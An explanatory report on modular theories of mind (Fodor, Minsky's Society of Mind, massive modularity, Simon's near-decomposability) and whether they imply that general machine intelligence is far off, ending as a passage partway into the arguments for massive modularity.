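# Modular minds, societies of agents and the distance to general machine intelligence

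## What a module, an agent and general intelligence are

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that each do a limited job and depend little on how the other parts work. Many psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have held that intelligence comes from many such parts working together, including parts for seeing, language and planning, and much smaller ones. Some people conclude that a machine with general intelligence must be a long way off, because engineers would have to understand and build each part. This report calls this the many-modules argument. Whether it is sound depends on what counts as a part, where the parts come from, and what a machine would have to do to count as generally intelligent.

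### Four senses of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its strictest meaning in 1983. His modules are fast, automatic systems with a narrow subject matter that cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while they work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine marks on Fodor's list, which include speed, a fixed place in the brain and characteristic ways of breaking down. A system qualifies if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important mark is the restriction on outside information, called informational encapsulation. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point different ways. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

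Fodor named face recognition as a plausible candidate for a module, and some of the evidence fits. Damage to a limited area of the brain can cause prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, while leaving the rest of a person's thinking normal. There is less support for a brain area that handles only faces. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex once thought to do so, also responds to cars and birds. It is also doubtful that face recognition is encapsulated. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) cite the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's example of a colleague whom people recognise at once in the corridor at work, but slowly or not at all in a foreign airport. Context evidently affects recognition, but a defender of Fodor could reply that the delay arises in memory or judgment, after the visual system has finished, and the example alone can't rule that out.

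Barrett and Kurzban do not see the delay as a problem, because they define a module as a system that natural selection shaped for a particular job, and such a system need not be encapsulated, automatic or fast. A face module would have a "proper domain", the faces of other people, and an "actual domain", anything face-like enough to set it off, which may include cars and birds. But to show that a module of this kind exists, a researcher has to show what problem it evolved to solve. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* argues that such claims are very hard to test, so researchers are nearly free to suppose a module for any task they imagine our ancestors faced.

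The same paper recommends a definition from network science that leaves evolution out. In this definition, the brain is a set of points joined by links, and a module is a cluster of points that have many links to one another and few to the rest. The network scientist Mark Newman's measure of modularity is the number of links inside clusters minus the number expected by chance, divided by the total number of links. For example, if a single link joins two triangles of points, six of the seven links lie inside the triangles. If the links were placed at random, with each point keeping its number of connections, the expected number inside the triangles would be 3.5. The excess is 2.5 links out of seven, or about 0.36.

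That sum doesn't include any information about what each point does. Whether face recognition is a module in the network sense depends on the wiring and on the scale of the map. If each point stands for a whole brain region, the fusiform face area is a single point, so it can only be part of a module.

Engineers use the word "module" more casually. *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules* gives the word's loosest everyday meaning as an "isolable functional sub-component", and a programmer would probably accept that. For example, a phone's face-unlock feature takes in an image and outputs a yes or a no, and a programmer can replace it without rewriting the rest of the phone's software. Human face recognition is not a module of this kind, because nobody designed it.

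Something can easily be a module in one of these senses but not in another. The phone's face-unlock meets Fodor's standard rather well, being quick, automatic, narrow and cut off from nearly everything else stored on the phone, yet it has no evolutionary history. An internet search engine, an example Barrett and Kurzban borrow from the psychologist Steven Pinker, does one specialised job but can draw on the whole internet, so it is far from encapsulated. Brains could show a similar mismatch. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* reports Barrett's suggestion that selection may have favoured larger brains simply for their processing power. Distinct clusters of connections could then have appeared as a by-product of size, without any new specialised jobs.

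### Having parts and having to build them

People often confuse the question of whether a finished system has specialised parts with the question of whether those parts had to be designed, or to evolve, one by one. Finding specialised parts in a system doesn't settle how they had to arise.

Fodor counts innateness among his nine marks of a module, but other theorists separate innateness from modularity. *What are modules and what is their role in development* (Butterfill, 2007) cites the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who considers innateness "orthogonal" to modularity, meaning that a part can be a module whether or not it is inborn. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a view on which newborns have only some perceptual systems and general ways of learning, and every other system in the adult mind develops through interaction with the world. On this view,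 an adult could have a specialised face system that no one is born with. Alternatively, an infant might inherit a rough template that draws its attention to face-like things, and learn the rest.

Functional specialisation means that a part of a system contributes much more to some tasks than to others, however that difference arose. Emergent modularity is functional specialisation that forms during training or development without anyone designing it.

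The difference is large for an engineer. If a mind has a thousand specialised parts and each needs its own design, the engineer faces a thousand design problems. If a general learning process produces most of the parts, the engineer has to get that process right and supply it with suitable experience. This may still be very hard, but the difficulty no longer grows with the number of parts. Real cases could lie anywhere in between, since a learning process may need some built-in parts before it can learn anything useful.

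### Why complex systems tend to have parts

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to have parts, even without a designer. His 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity* tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 pieces and have to put down their work whenever the telephone rings. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora first makes stable units of ten pieces, then joins ten units into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100, then 10, then 1), but when he is interrupted he loses only the one in his hands.

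If the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one piece is 0.01, Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million. Hora finishes a given assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Tempus loses about 100 pieces of work per interruption on average, and Hora loses about five. Simon used these figures to estimate that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2.3 million placements of a piece for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000. Simon warned against treating the number as a serious estimate for biology. He concluded that complex forms arise far sooner when there are stable intermediate forms on the way, so the complex forms we find will mostly be made of parts within parts. Random combination is enough to start the process, because stable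 forms last long enough to be built upon.

Simon calls the resulting structure near-decomposability. A nearly decomposable system has strong interactions within its parts and weak, but not negligible, interactions between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after several hours the temperature within each room has evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

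This is close to the network sense of "module", but it also describes behaviour over time. It is a matter of degree, too. *The architecture of complexity*, a later commentary with the same title as Simon's essay, points out that real systems have connections that cut across the nested parts, and that Simon could only hope these matter less than the rest.

Simon's watchmaker parable complicates the many-modules argument. Hora does have to make every subassembly, but Simon uses only stability and time, without a designer, to explain why nature contains so many systems with parts. Finding parts in a mind is therefore poor evidence that anybody would have to plan them.

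### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, and passes a number to the next layer. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. People choose the general layout, the data and the measure of error, but they do not set the weights by hand. Face unlock on a phone usually uses such a network, so a component that engineers fit into a larger system can have internal workings that were learned in training.

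A large language model is a very large neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next word in a text. Developers then usually train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, considers next-word prediction a special task because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Programmers don't write separate parts for grammar or geography, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether training has produced them.

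### Two kinds of agent

"Agent" has an older and a newer meaning in this debate, and they are nearly opposites. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the word in the older sense, for the smallest members of what he called the society of mind, which are simple processes that each do one small job. *Examining the Society of Mind* describes each agent as about the size of a typical component of a computer program. In Minsky's theory, agents have no intelligence of their own, and intelligence comes only from the way they combine.

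A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools such as a search engine, and reacts to the results. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a team of such agents that writes a financial report. One agent assigns the work and combines the results, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures from the filings, and another runs code to analyse trends. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the members of such a society of specialists may all be copies of a single model. Their specialities then come from their instructions and tools. Each member can already read, write and reason across many subjects, which no agent in Minsky's sense can do, so the team can show at most what a group adds to capable members, not how intelligence arises from mindless pieces.

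### General AI

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means a machine, or a set of machines, that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work at a human level. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever a task needs human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

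How general a system is and how well it performs are separate questions. In Musser's comparison, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. This is part of why people disagree about whether general AI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought general AI had arrived, and so did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) replied that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Infobae suspects that those who say "already" mostly have in mind a system that does well-defined work under human supervision, and that those who say "not yet" mean one that could work unsupervised or one that surpasses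 everybody.

Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it. They list ten faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system with a sample of adults on each. These faculties are abilities, so a machine could have all ten without having ten corresponding components. They also propose testing a system whole, with its built-in tools and modules, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may not separate cleanly. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model scores as more intelligent when it has better tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

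A group of machines could also meet this standard. Tomašev and colleagues think that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general on its own, that pass tasks to whichever member has the right skill or tool. The machines must work together, however. The AGI Society points out that abilities shown by several systems are not thereby abilities of any one of them. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger, internal model produced the solution that the company proposed in September 2026, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. Producing the proposed proof therefore doesn't count as one of Astra's abilities. It might count as an ability of the two models together if they could do such work routinely. Tomašev and colleagues propose much the same test for a patchwork,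 which must regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

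## Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky set out his theory of mindless agents in *The Society of Mind*, his 1986 book of 270 short essays.

### A child building a tower

In *The World of Blocks*, an early chapter of the book, Minsky imagines a child playing with blocks while an agent called Builder is in control. Builder's job, making towers, is too complicated for any simple agent, so Builder switches on others, including Add, which puts one more block on the pile. Adding a block is still too complicated, so Add switches on Find, to locate a spare block, and Get, to fetch it. Find depends on See, and Get depends on Grasp and Move.

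Even these small jobs are hard. See has to pick out blocks of any colour or size, even in bad light or when other objects partly hide them. Move has to steer the arm around the tower and the child's face. Find must not choose a block that is holding the tower up, so it needs some information about what the child is building. Minsky concluded that common sense is a huge collection of practical skills, and that it seems simple only because adults have forgotten how they acquired it.

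To keep every agent mindless, Minsky followed a strict rule that whenever an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of agents that do simpler things. Otherwise the theory would resemble the 19th-century chess-playing machine that worked because a man was hiding inside.

Under this rule, someone who watches Builder from outside will say that it knows how to build towers, but someone who looks inside will find only a few switches that turn one another on and off, none of which contains any knowledge of towers. Minsky argued that the skill lies in how the parts work together. He called Builder an "agency" when he meant the thing that seems to know its job, and an "agent" when he meant one switch among others. Similarly, for a driver, a car's steering wheel is a device for changing direction, while for a mechanic it is a part that turns a shaft, which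 turns a gear, which pulls a rod.

The example came from a real project of the late 1960s, in which Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built a robot with a camera and a hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, a funding request to the US Defense Department, recalls how proud the group had been when the computer first saw a single cube, well lit and free of shadows, clearly enough to add it to a tower. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) described what went wrong. One researcher's program looked for the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were only decoration on a surface. Another program looked for surfaces by their texture and shading, and it too worked only some of the time. The group decided it had to combine methods. This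 made the robot more robust, but by Minsky's own account neither it nor its descendants ever became really reliable. The project is therefore good evidence that the single methods of the 1960s were inadequate, but much weaker evidence that combining methods is enough.

### How agencies compete

Children also like to knock towers down, so in *Conflict* Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker to do this. He supposes that a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, has switched on both Wrecker and Builder. They conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. Play-with-Blocks itself competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three come under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

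Minsky assumed that conflicts tend to move upward through this hierarchy. While Builder and Wrecker are in conflict, Play-with-Blocks weakens and becomes less able to suppress its rivals. If the conflict goes on, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep may take over. The book's *Glossary of Terms* calls this the Principle of Non-Compromise: the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the lower that agent's standing among its competitors. The principle explains how a mind with no one in charge could avoid getting stuck, but not whether Builder or Wrecker should have won.

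### Memory, frames, censors and the B-brain

If thinking consists of turning agents on and off, remembering could consist of turning the same agents on again. *K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979) proposed a mechanism for this, the K-line or knowledge-line, some years before the book. When someone solves a problem, a K-line forms as a wire-like connection to whichever agents are active at the time. Activating it later turns those agents on again, which partly restores the person's earlier state of mind.

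The book's chapter *K-Lines* illustrates this with a suggestion from Kenneth Haase, an MIT student. If you cover your hands in red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will have red marks on it, and next time you can take out all the red tools at the start. If you use a different colour for each job, some tools will have several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines. Minsky noticed that a wrench you tried and found to be the wrong size would also end up red. He wrote that K-lines would need "more clever policies", but did not elaborate.

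K-lines also help with communication between agents. In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Push Singh, an MIT doctoral student who worked with Minsky, explains that simple agents could hardly understand one another's messages, because the less an agent does, the less its signals have in common with those of other agents. A K-line avoids this problem because it carries no message. When a person sees an apple, a K-line for apples sets off one response in the agency for colour, another in the agency for taste, and so on. Each agency works in its own terms, so nothing has to translate between them.

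A frame is a structure for knowledge about a familiar kind of thing. *Frames of Mind* compares it to an application form with blanks. A frame for a chair has blanks for a seat, a back and legs, and seeing a particular chair means filling them in. Minsky cared more about sets of frames that share blanks than about single frames. For example, a mind could have a frame for each angle from which it might view a cube. These frames would share blanks for the six faces, so what the mind learned from one angle would be available when it switched to another. In *The Frame Idea* he wrote that he was surprised when other researchers took up single frames and ignored these sets.

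Censors hold knowledge about what not to do. Singh explains that a suppressor blocks a bad action, while a censor acts earlier and blocks the line of thought that usually leads to it. Minsky credited Freud with the idea and complained that computer scientists had ignored it completely. He thought such negative knowledge might make up most of what a person knows, and that people rarely notice it because its only effect is to prevent certain things from happening.

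The last of these mechanisms lets a mind notice its own mistakes. In *B-Brains*, Minsky divides the brain in two. The A-brain is connected to the outside world, and the B-brain is connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself or has become lost in detail, and suppress some of the active agents. It can do this without knowing what the A-brain is working on, much as a management consultant can help a firm without knowing its trade. A B-brain might also mistakenly interrupt the adding of a long column of numbers, because the task looks like a pointless loop. Minsky suggested that a person would feel this as boredom. A C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on, but he warned that two parts that watched each other too closely might make the whole system unstable.

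### Four other ways to coordinate many parts

Other designs also divide thinking among specialists, and they differ most in how they coordinate those specialists. The conflict over the tower is a convenient example for comparing the designs, although their inventors did not use it.

In the 1950s the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, a system for recognising patterns such as printed letters. Its parts are called "demons", and some of them detect simple features, such as a horizontal bar. Above these is one demon for each letter, which "shouts" by producing a number that is larger the more of that letter's features are present. A final demon picks the letter with the largest number. Under this scheme Builder and Wrecker would each produce a number and the higher one would win immediately, so the design suits a single choice better than a job with many steps. Pandemonium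 also had a definite way to learn, by adjusting how much each feature counts.

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, used a shared store of data called a blackboard. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* credits the image to Allen Newell, another founder of AI, who pictured mathematicians gathering round a blackboard to solve a problem. In Hearsay-II, separate programs dealt with sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each read guesses from the blackboard and added its own, so a guess about a word could help identify an unclear sound. A scheduler estimated which of the waiting programs was most worth running next. In the tower case, "add a block" and "knock it down" would both go on the blackboard, and the scheduler would choose. This design depends heavily on the scheduler, and Singh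 reports that good ways to control blackboard systems proved very hard to find. Nobody had built one with thousands of specialists, most of which would have been unable to read what the others wrote.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, did without both the shared store and the scheduler in his 1986 subsumption architecture. The robot has layers of behaviour that all run at the same time, each with its own link from sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next wanders, and a higher one heads for distant places. A higher layer can override the signals of a lower one, and if the higher layer fails, the lower ones carry on. Builder and Wrecker would not need to compete, because the engineer would have decided in advance which overrides the other and when. This worked well for simple robots, but it requires a person to anticipate the conflicts.

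In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory as an account of human consciousness. According to Scientific American, specialised modules work mostly on their own, but about ten times a second they compete to put information into a small shared store, the workspace. The module with the highest confidence in its information wins, and every other module then receives that information and may use it. If Wrecker won, its signal would reach Builder, and also the parts of the mind that deal with noise or with a parent asleep next door. The competition determines what the whole mind attends to, and any module can respond.

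Minsky distrusted anything that looked like a centre, and called it absurd to suppose that all mental events come together in one special place where a "self" experiences them. This objection does not refute Baars's workspace, which is only a channel and not an inner person. Translation is a more serious difficulty, since modules for sight and hearing use different codes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux suppose that the connecting neurons learn to translate. Dehaene concedes that the details are vague and calls the workspace more an idea than a theory.

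### What the theory leaves out

Minsky's book is also vague in places that matter to anyone who wants to build such a mind. It says a good deal about kinds of learning, of which Singh lists four: storing separate examples, finding one description that covers several, drawing analogies, and restating old knowledge in a new form. It also describes "protospecialists", crude inborn agencies for needs such as food and warmth, which improve by using agencies that develop later. What Minsky called Papert's Principle holds that some of the most important steps in growing up are new ways of managing skills a child already has. But these are mostly descriptions of what learning achieves, not a procedure by which a mind without Builder could acquire it. The remark about cleverer policies for K-lines is a smaller example of the same gap.

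The book is no more specific about conflict. It does not say how to measure an agent's strength, or how fast conflict among its subordinates should reduce it. The Principle of Non-Compromise also comes in two versions. In the book, an agent whose subordinates remain in conflict loses out to its competitors. Singh describes a more constructive version, in which a manager responds to a conflict by bringing in a third agent with a different view of the problem. The two are compatible, but a programmer would have to decide when to use each, with little help from the book.

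Singh acknowledges that few people had tried to implement much of the theory. Robert Hearn wrote a small programming language based on K-lines and used related ideas to control a simulated robot. Pattie Maes built a planning system directly inspired by the theory. Neither comes close to a whole society of mind. Allen Newell's Soar, by contrast, had been through a series of working versions by 2003. It is a general design for a thinking program that uses as few basic mechanisms as possible, which is nearly the opposite of Minsky's approach.

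Singh's explanation is that Minsky was ahead of his time, because few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could think comfortably about vision, language, learning and planning all at once. That may be part of the reason, but Singh also says that Minsky presented the theory in fragments and scattered its mechanical details throughout the book. Minsky himself wrote in the *Prologue* that the ideas were "tied in tangled webs". He had already answered the demand for detail in 1977, when he argued that details are no use if machines that have them still can't think. This is a fair defence of a research programme but a weaker defence of a theory, since without the details nobody can find out whether the machine would think.

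Minsky meant *The Emotion Machine* (2006) to help with this, and he told Discover magazine that it was a plan for building a machine. Its theme is that people are resourceful because they have several ways to do everything, and can switch from words to pictures or logic when one fails. Singh, who wrote about the book before it appeared, says that K-lines became the means of switching between whole ways of thinking, and that the A-brain and B-brain grew into six levels, from simple reactions up to self-ideals. The new book thus said more about what the managers do. Minsky told Discover that he had been unable to get research support to build something so different, because government agencies wanted to know what he would do in each month of a contract.

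### Against a single principle

Minsky thought the search for a few basic mechanisms was a mistake, so Soar's success as a program did not change his mind. He accused psychologists of "physics envy", a wish to find a few laws of thought as powerful as Newton's laws of motion. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan's (2026) revised account of a 1993 interview, Minsky makes the same charge against AI researchers.

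One of Minsky's reasons was practical. A system that understands something in only one way gets stuck when the world changes and that way stops working. People usually have something else to try. Someone whose television has gone dead will check the plug, then perhaps slap the set. If that fails, they will look for a repairman, which turns an electrical problem into a social one. Minsky told Horgan that he couldn't get this lesson across to his colleagues.

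His other reason came from biology. Minsky pointed out that a neuroscience textbook lists hundreds of brain parts that do different things, and asked why a brain that ran on a few principles would need so many. He thought evolution had added each part as a kludge, an engineer's word for an improvised fix, and that many parts exist to correct the faults of older ones. This is a plausible description of the brain, but it has a weakness as an argument against simple principles, because natural selection is a fairly simple process and, in Minsky's account, it produced those parts without a plan. Minsky might have replied that evolution took half a billion years to do this, and that he suspected each brain centre has several learning mechanisms from birth.

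Minsky concluded that AI researchers should work on how to manage many methods. In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a November 2010 interview, he recommended finding 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problems, plus a higher-level part that works out what kind of problem it faces and which method to use. He complained that most researchers had one favourite idea, such as statistics, logic or simulated evolution, and tried to solve everything with it, which he called a disease of his profession. He allowed that they were improving their separate methods and that someone might eventually combine them.

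The interviewer suggested that IBM's Watson, which was about to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, already did what Minsky recommended, since it mixed logic, machine learning and databases. Minsky suspected that it might be matching keywords without understanding the questions, and wanted to see a scientific paper first. He evidently did not think a mixture of methods was enough, and a sceptic could fairly ask what mixture would have satisfied him.

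In the same interview he said he had heard of no machine that could answer a question that depends on knowing you can pull something with a string but can't push it. Large language models now answer such questions easily, and their developers use much the same training method for every subject. This counts against Minsky's expectation, in *Smart Machines*, that engineers would probably have to design different neural networks for stories, geometry, vision and so on. The finished mind could still be made of specialised parts, as he thought, because such parts can also form in training.

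### What Minsky said about dates

Minsky's recorded remarks about the timing of human-level AI vary a great deal and do not follow from the number of parts in his theory, which might seem to imply that such AI is very distant. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He made both statements before he and Papert developed the society of mind.

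Minsky probably did not make the most famous forecast attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser finds other reasons to distrust the article, including that it gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky said that at the time he actually shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981.

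Minsky gave a longer estimate at about the time *The Society of Mind* appeared. In *Consciousness is not a Window*, Ireson-Paine reproduces an exchange from Stewart Brand's book *The Media Lab*, in which Brand asks when machine intelligence will catch up with human intelligence and pass it. Minsky answers, "Between 100 and 500 years." This is the best evidence for counting him among those who thought general AI was far off, but in the reproduced passage he does not give the number of parts as the reason.

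Later he sounded more hopeful about what was possible. He told Discover that with five good programmers he could probably build the design in *The Emotion Machine* in three to five years, though this was an estimate for one program, not for human-level AI. When NOVA asked him in 2010 when true AI would arrive, he gave no date and said it depended entirely on the future of the economy. He recalled that in 1956 he and his colleagues had expected to need 30 or 40 years, and said he still thought that could have happened. He blamed the delay on the disappearance of the great laboratories, the shortage of university posts and the search for one magic method. He also estimated that the nervous system had several hundred specialised organs, and said he didn't think an intelligent machine was so hard to build.

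## Modular theories of the human mind and what they imply for machines

Minsky thought the whole mind was made of specialised parts, including those used for reasoning as well as seeing. Jerry Fodor limited such parts mainly to perception and thought nobody understood how reasoning worked. Evolutionary psychologists later argued again that the whole mind was made of specialised parts, though their reasons differed from Minsky's.

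Both of these later theories gave people reasons to doubt AI. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett (1988) recalls a debate at Tufts University in March 1978 at which Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the field. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby wrote in 1994 that no AI system of the day could solve the problems our ancestors solved to survive.

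### Fodor's modules

In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor starts from reflexes. If a friend you trust completely jabs a finger towards your eye, you still blink, because the reflex has no access to what you think of your friend. A reflex also involves no inference, whereas choosing a chess move depends on both knowledge and inference. Fodor thought that perception falls in between, because getting from patterns of light to objects takes complicated inferences, but these draw on a limited stock of information. He compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own private database. He saw this limit as an advantage, since an animal that saw whatever it hoped to see would not survive long.

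The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other features that accompany this encapsulation. A module's subject matter might be as narrow as colour or the grammar of sentences. Its operation is automatic, so an English speaker can't hear English as mere noise. It is also fast, which means taking half a second or less. The rest of the mind receives its result but not the intermediate steps. Its outputs are "shallow", meaning roughly that they take little computation and are not very theoretical. Vision might deliver the concept of a dog, for example, but not that of a proton. A module also develops on a regular schedule, as language does in children.

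Perception may be less sealed off than Fodor thought. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle, and "peel" when it mentions an orange. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Sceptics reply that many supposed effects of belief on perception are effects of judgment, memory or attention. The dispute has little bearing on Fodor's pessimism, which was about reasoning.

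### Why he thought reasoning was different

Fodor gave two reasons why a module could not decide what to believe. One is that any belief may turn out to bear on any other, a property he called being "isotropic". Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, quotes an example from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny. Max's confederate says that he drew money from their London bank today. Max might doubt him because it is a public holiday, because the whole city had a blackout, or because someone saw the man in New York at lunchtime, and nobody could list in advance all the facts that might matter.

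The other reason is that support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. Fodor called this property "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Max could go on trusting his confederate by supposing that the bank opened for the holiday, that the reports of a blackout were false and that the witness in New York was mistaken. Each supposition is possible, but together they make a more complicated story than a simple lie. Max can't discover this by examining any one belief.

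A Fodorian module can't do this kind of work because it has no access to what the rest of the mind knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as difficult to resist, as long as "module" keeps Fodor's meaning. Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it, and he called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science". Scientists make progress by finding parts they can study in isolation, and a process that may draw on anything the mind knows has no such parts.

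This was also an attack on much of the AI of his day. Fodor dismissed frames, scripts and expert systems as "jumped-up habits". He thought they captured routine but missed the ability to connect seemingly unrelated subjects. If he was right, giving a machine more frames like Minsky's would not make it reason.

### The robot and the tea-cup

Fodor's favourite illustration was the frame problem, which began as a technical puzzle in logic and has nothing to do with Minsky's frames. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a program with one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. It can't deduce that the object is still blue, because neither rule rules out a change of colour when an object moves. A programmer could add a rule for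 each property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 rules. Logicians have since found ways to express the general assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them, which more or less solves this version of the problem.

The version that interested Fodor is harder. Suppose a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. Its database contains the cup's position, the room's temperature, the date, the colour of the teapot and a vast number of other facts. The robot obviously has to update the cup's position, and it can leave the temperature alone. But if there was a spoon in the cup, it has to update the spoon's position too.

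The robot could check every fact it has, but if it knew as much as a person, it would have to check all of those facts every time it moved an arm. It could update only the facts about the cup and the cupboard, but then it would lose track of the spoon. Or it could check only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on what it is doing. That the cup can now be filled matters if the robot is making tea, while the newly exposed shelf under the cup matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, since the robot has to pick out the relevant features of a situation to recognise what kind of situation it is in.

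Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. Faster search doesn't solve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has thought to combine the two words.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that people also overlook consequences, so a robot need not be perfect. Dietrich and Fields similarly object that Fodor's theory assumes an ideal of rationality. These objections lower the standard a machine has to meet, but Fodor could still ask how a mind that considers only some of what it knows picks a sensible part of it.

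### An argument against computation itself

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that the difficulty is a basic problem for the classical computational theory of mind, which he had helped to found. On this theory, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain, and these operations depend only on the symbols' form. *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) reconstructs his argument from an example. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. The symbol for the thought has the same form in both cases. Because people are sensitive to how much a thought complicates their plans, Fodor concluded that their thinking can't depend on form alone.

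Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating. It depends on the premise that if a thought's effect came from some fixed feature of it, the thought would have to complicate every plan by the same amount. But a fixed feature can have different effects in different surroundings, just as a key with a fixed shape opens one lock and not another. A program could compare the symbol for "no wind" with the steps of each plan and find a clash only in the plan to sail. This seems a good reply to the argument of 2000, but it doesn't help the robot with the tea-cup, because a program would still have to identify the wind as something to check. Ludwig and Schneider treat relevance as a separate problem.

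Carruthers questions whether ordinary thinking is as global as Fodor supposed. Fodor's main evidence came from science, where distant subjects do bear on one another. But scientists have colleagues, written records and years to work, while someone deciding whether to believe a remark may have a few seconds. Carruthers suggests that a module for understanding other people could handle Max's case with a small database. It would query the rest of the mind about whether the confederate really took out the money, and conclude that he was lying if the answer was no. This is plausible but incomplete, because some other part of Max's mind still has to recognise that the public holiday matters.

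Fodor held that the classical theory was the only remotely plausible account of the thinking mind that anyone had, and that it could not explain general reasoning. He did not conclude that no machine could ever think.

### The case for modules everywhere

Massive modularity is the thesis that the whole mind, including reasoning, consists largely of evolved specialised systems. Tooby and Cosmides compare the mind to a confederation of hundreds or thousands of dedicated computers, including ones for recognising faces, working out where someone is looking and detecting cheats. These systems cannot all be modules in Fodor's sense, and he called the idea modularity "gone mad". Carruthers, who wrote the fullest defence of the thesis, dropped the requirements that modules be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense, work fast and produce shallow outputs.

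Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, sets out the two main arguments that Cosmides and Tooby offered. The optimality argument holds that specialists do better:

1. When two problems need different solutions, one solution for both is usually worse than two specialised ones.
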